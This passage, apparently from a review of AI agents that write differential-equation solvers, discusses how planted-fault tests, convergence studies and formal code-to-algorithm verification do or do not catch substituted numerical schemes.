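For seven of the tasks in the experiment, Ning and colleagues tried the checks on faults they had planted and on the real failed programs. The checks caught all seven planted faults but only one of the seven real failures. Each planted fault violated a rule that a check measured, whereas most of the real mistakes did not. Similarly, if a user plants backward Euler in a copy of the rod solver and the tests catch it, the user still learns little about whether they would catch other substitutions.

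The final grade on the differential-equation tasks required a relative error of at most 0.001 and a solve time of at most 30 seconds. A program with a substituted scheme could meet both limits. To enforce a scheme, the prepared checks would have to test the scheme itself, as the Numerov check does.

### Agents that run their own convergence studies

Some agents already carry out the middle of the acceptance check. The agent from *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* starts with a detailed derivation and working code for a simple equation. It then derives the matrix equations for a new problem, adapts the code, and runs a convergence study.

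This saves the user work, but the study can share the solver's mistakes, like any test that an agent writes for itself. If the agent wrongly takes the rod's diffusivity to be 1.1, it will also derive the source term from that value, and the program will still pass at second order. A user can treat the agent's study as a first result and repeat it with a source term derived from the written request.

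The same review describes a more formal approach by Oschatz and colleagues. They combined program analysis with mathematical derivations to connect a solver's floating-point code to its discrete algorithm, and the algorithm to the differential equation. A substituted scheme would break the connection between code and algorithm. So far they have worked it out, partly by hand, for a spectral solver of the one-dimensional Poisson equation.
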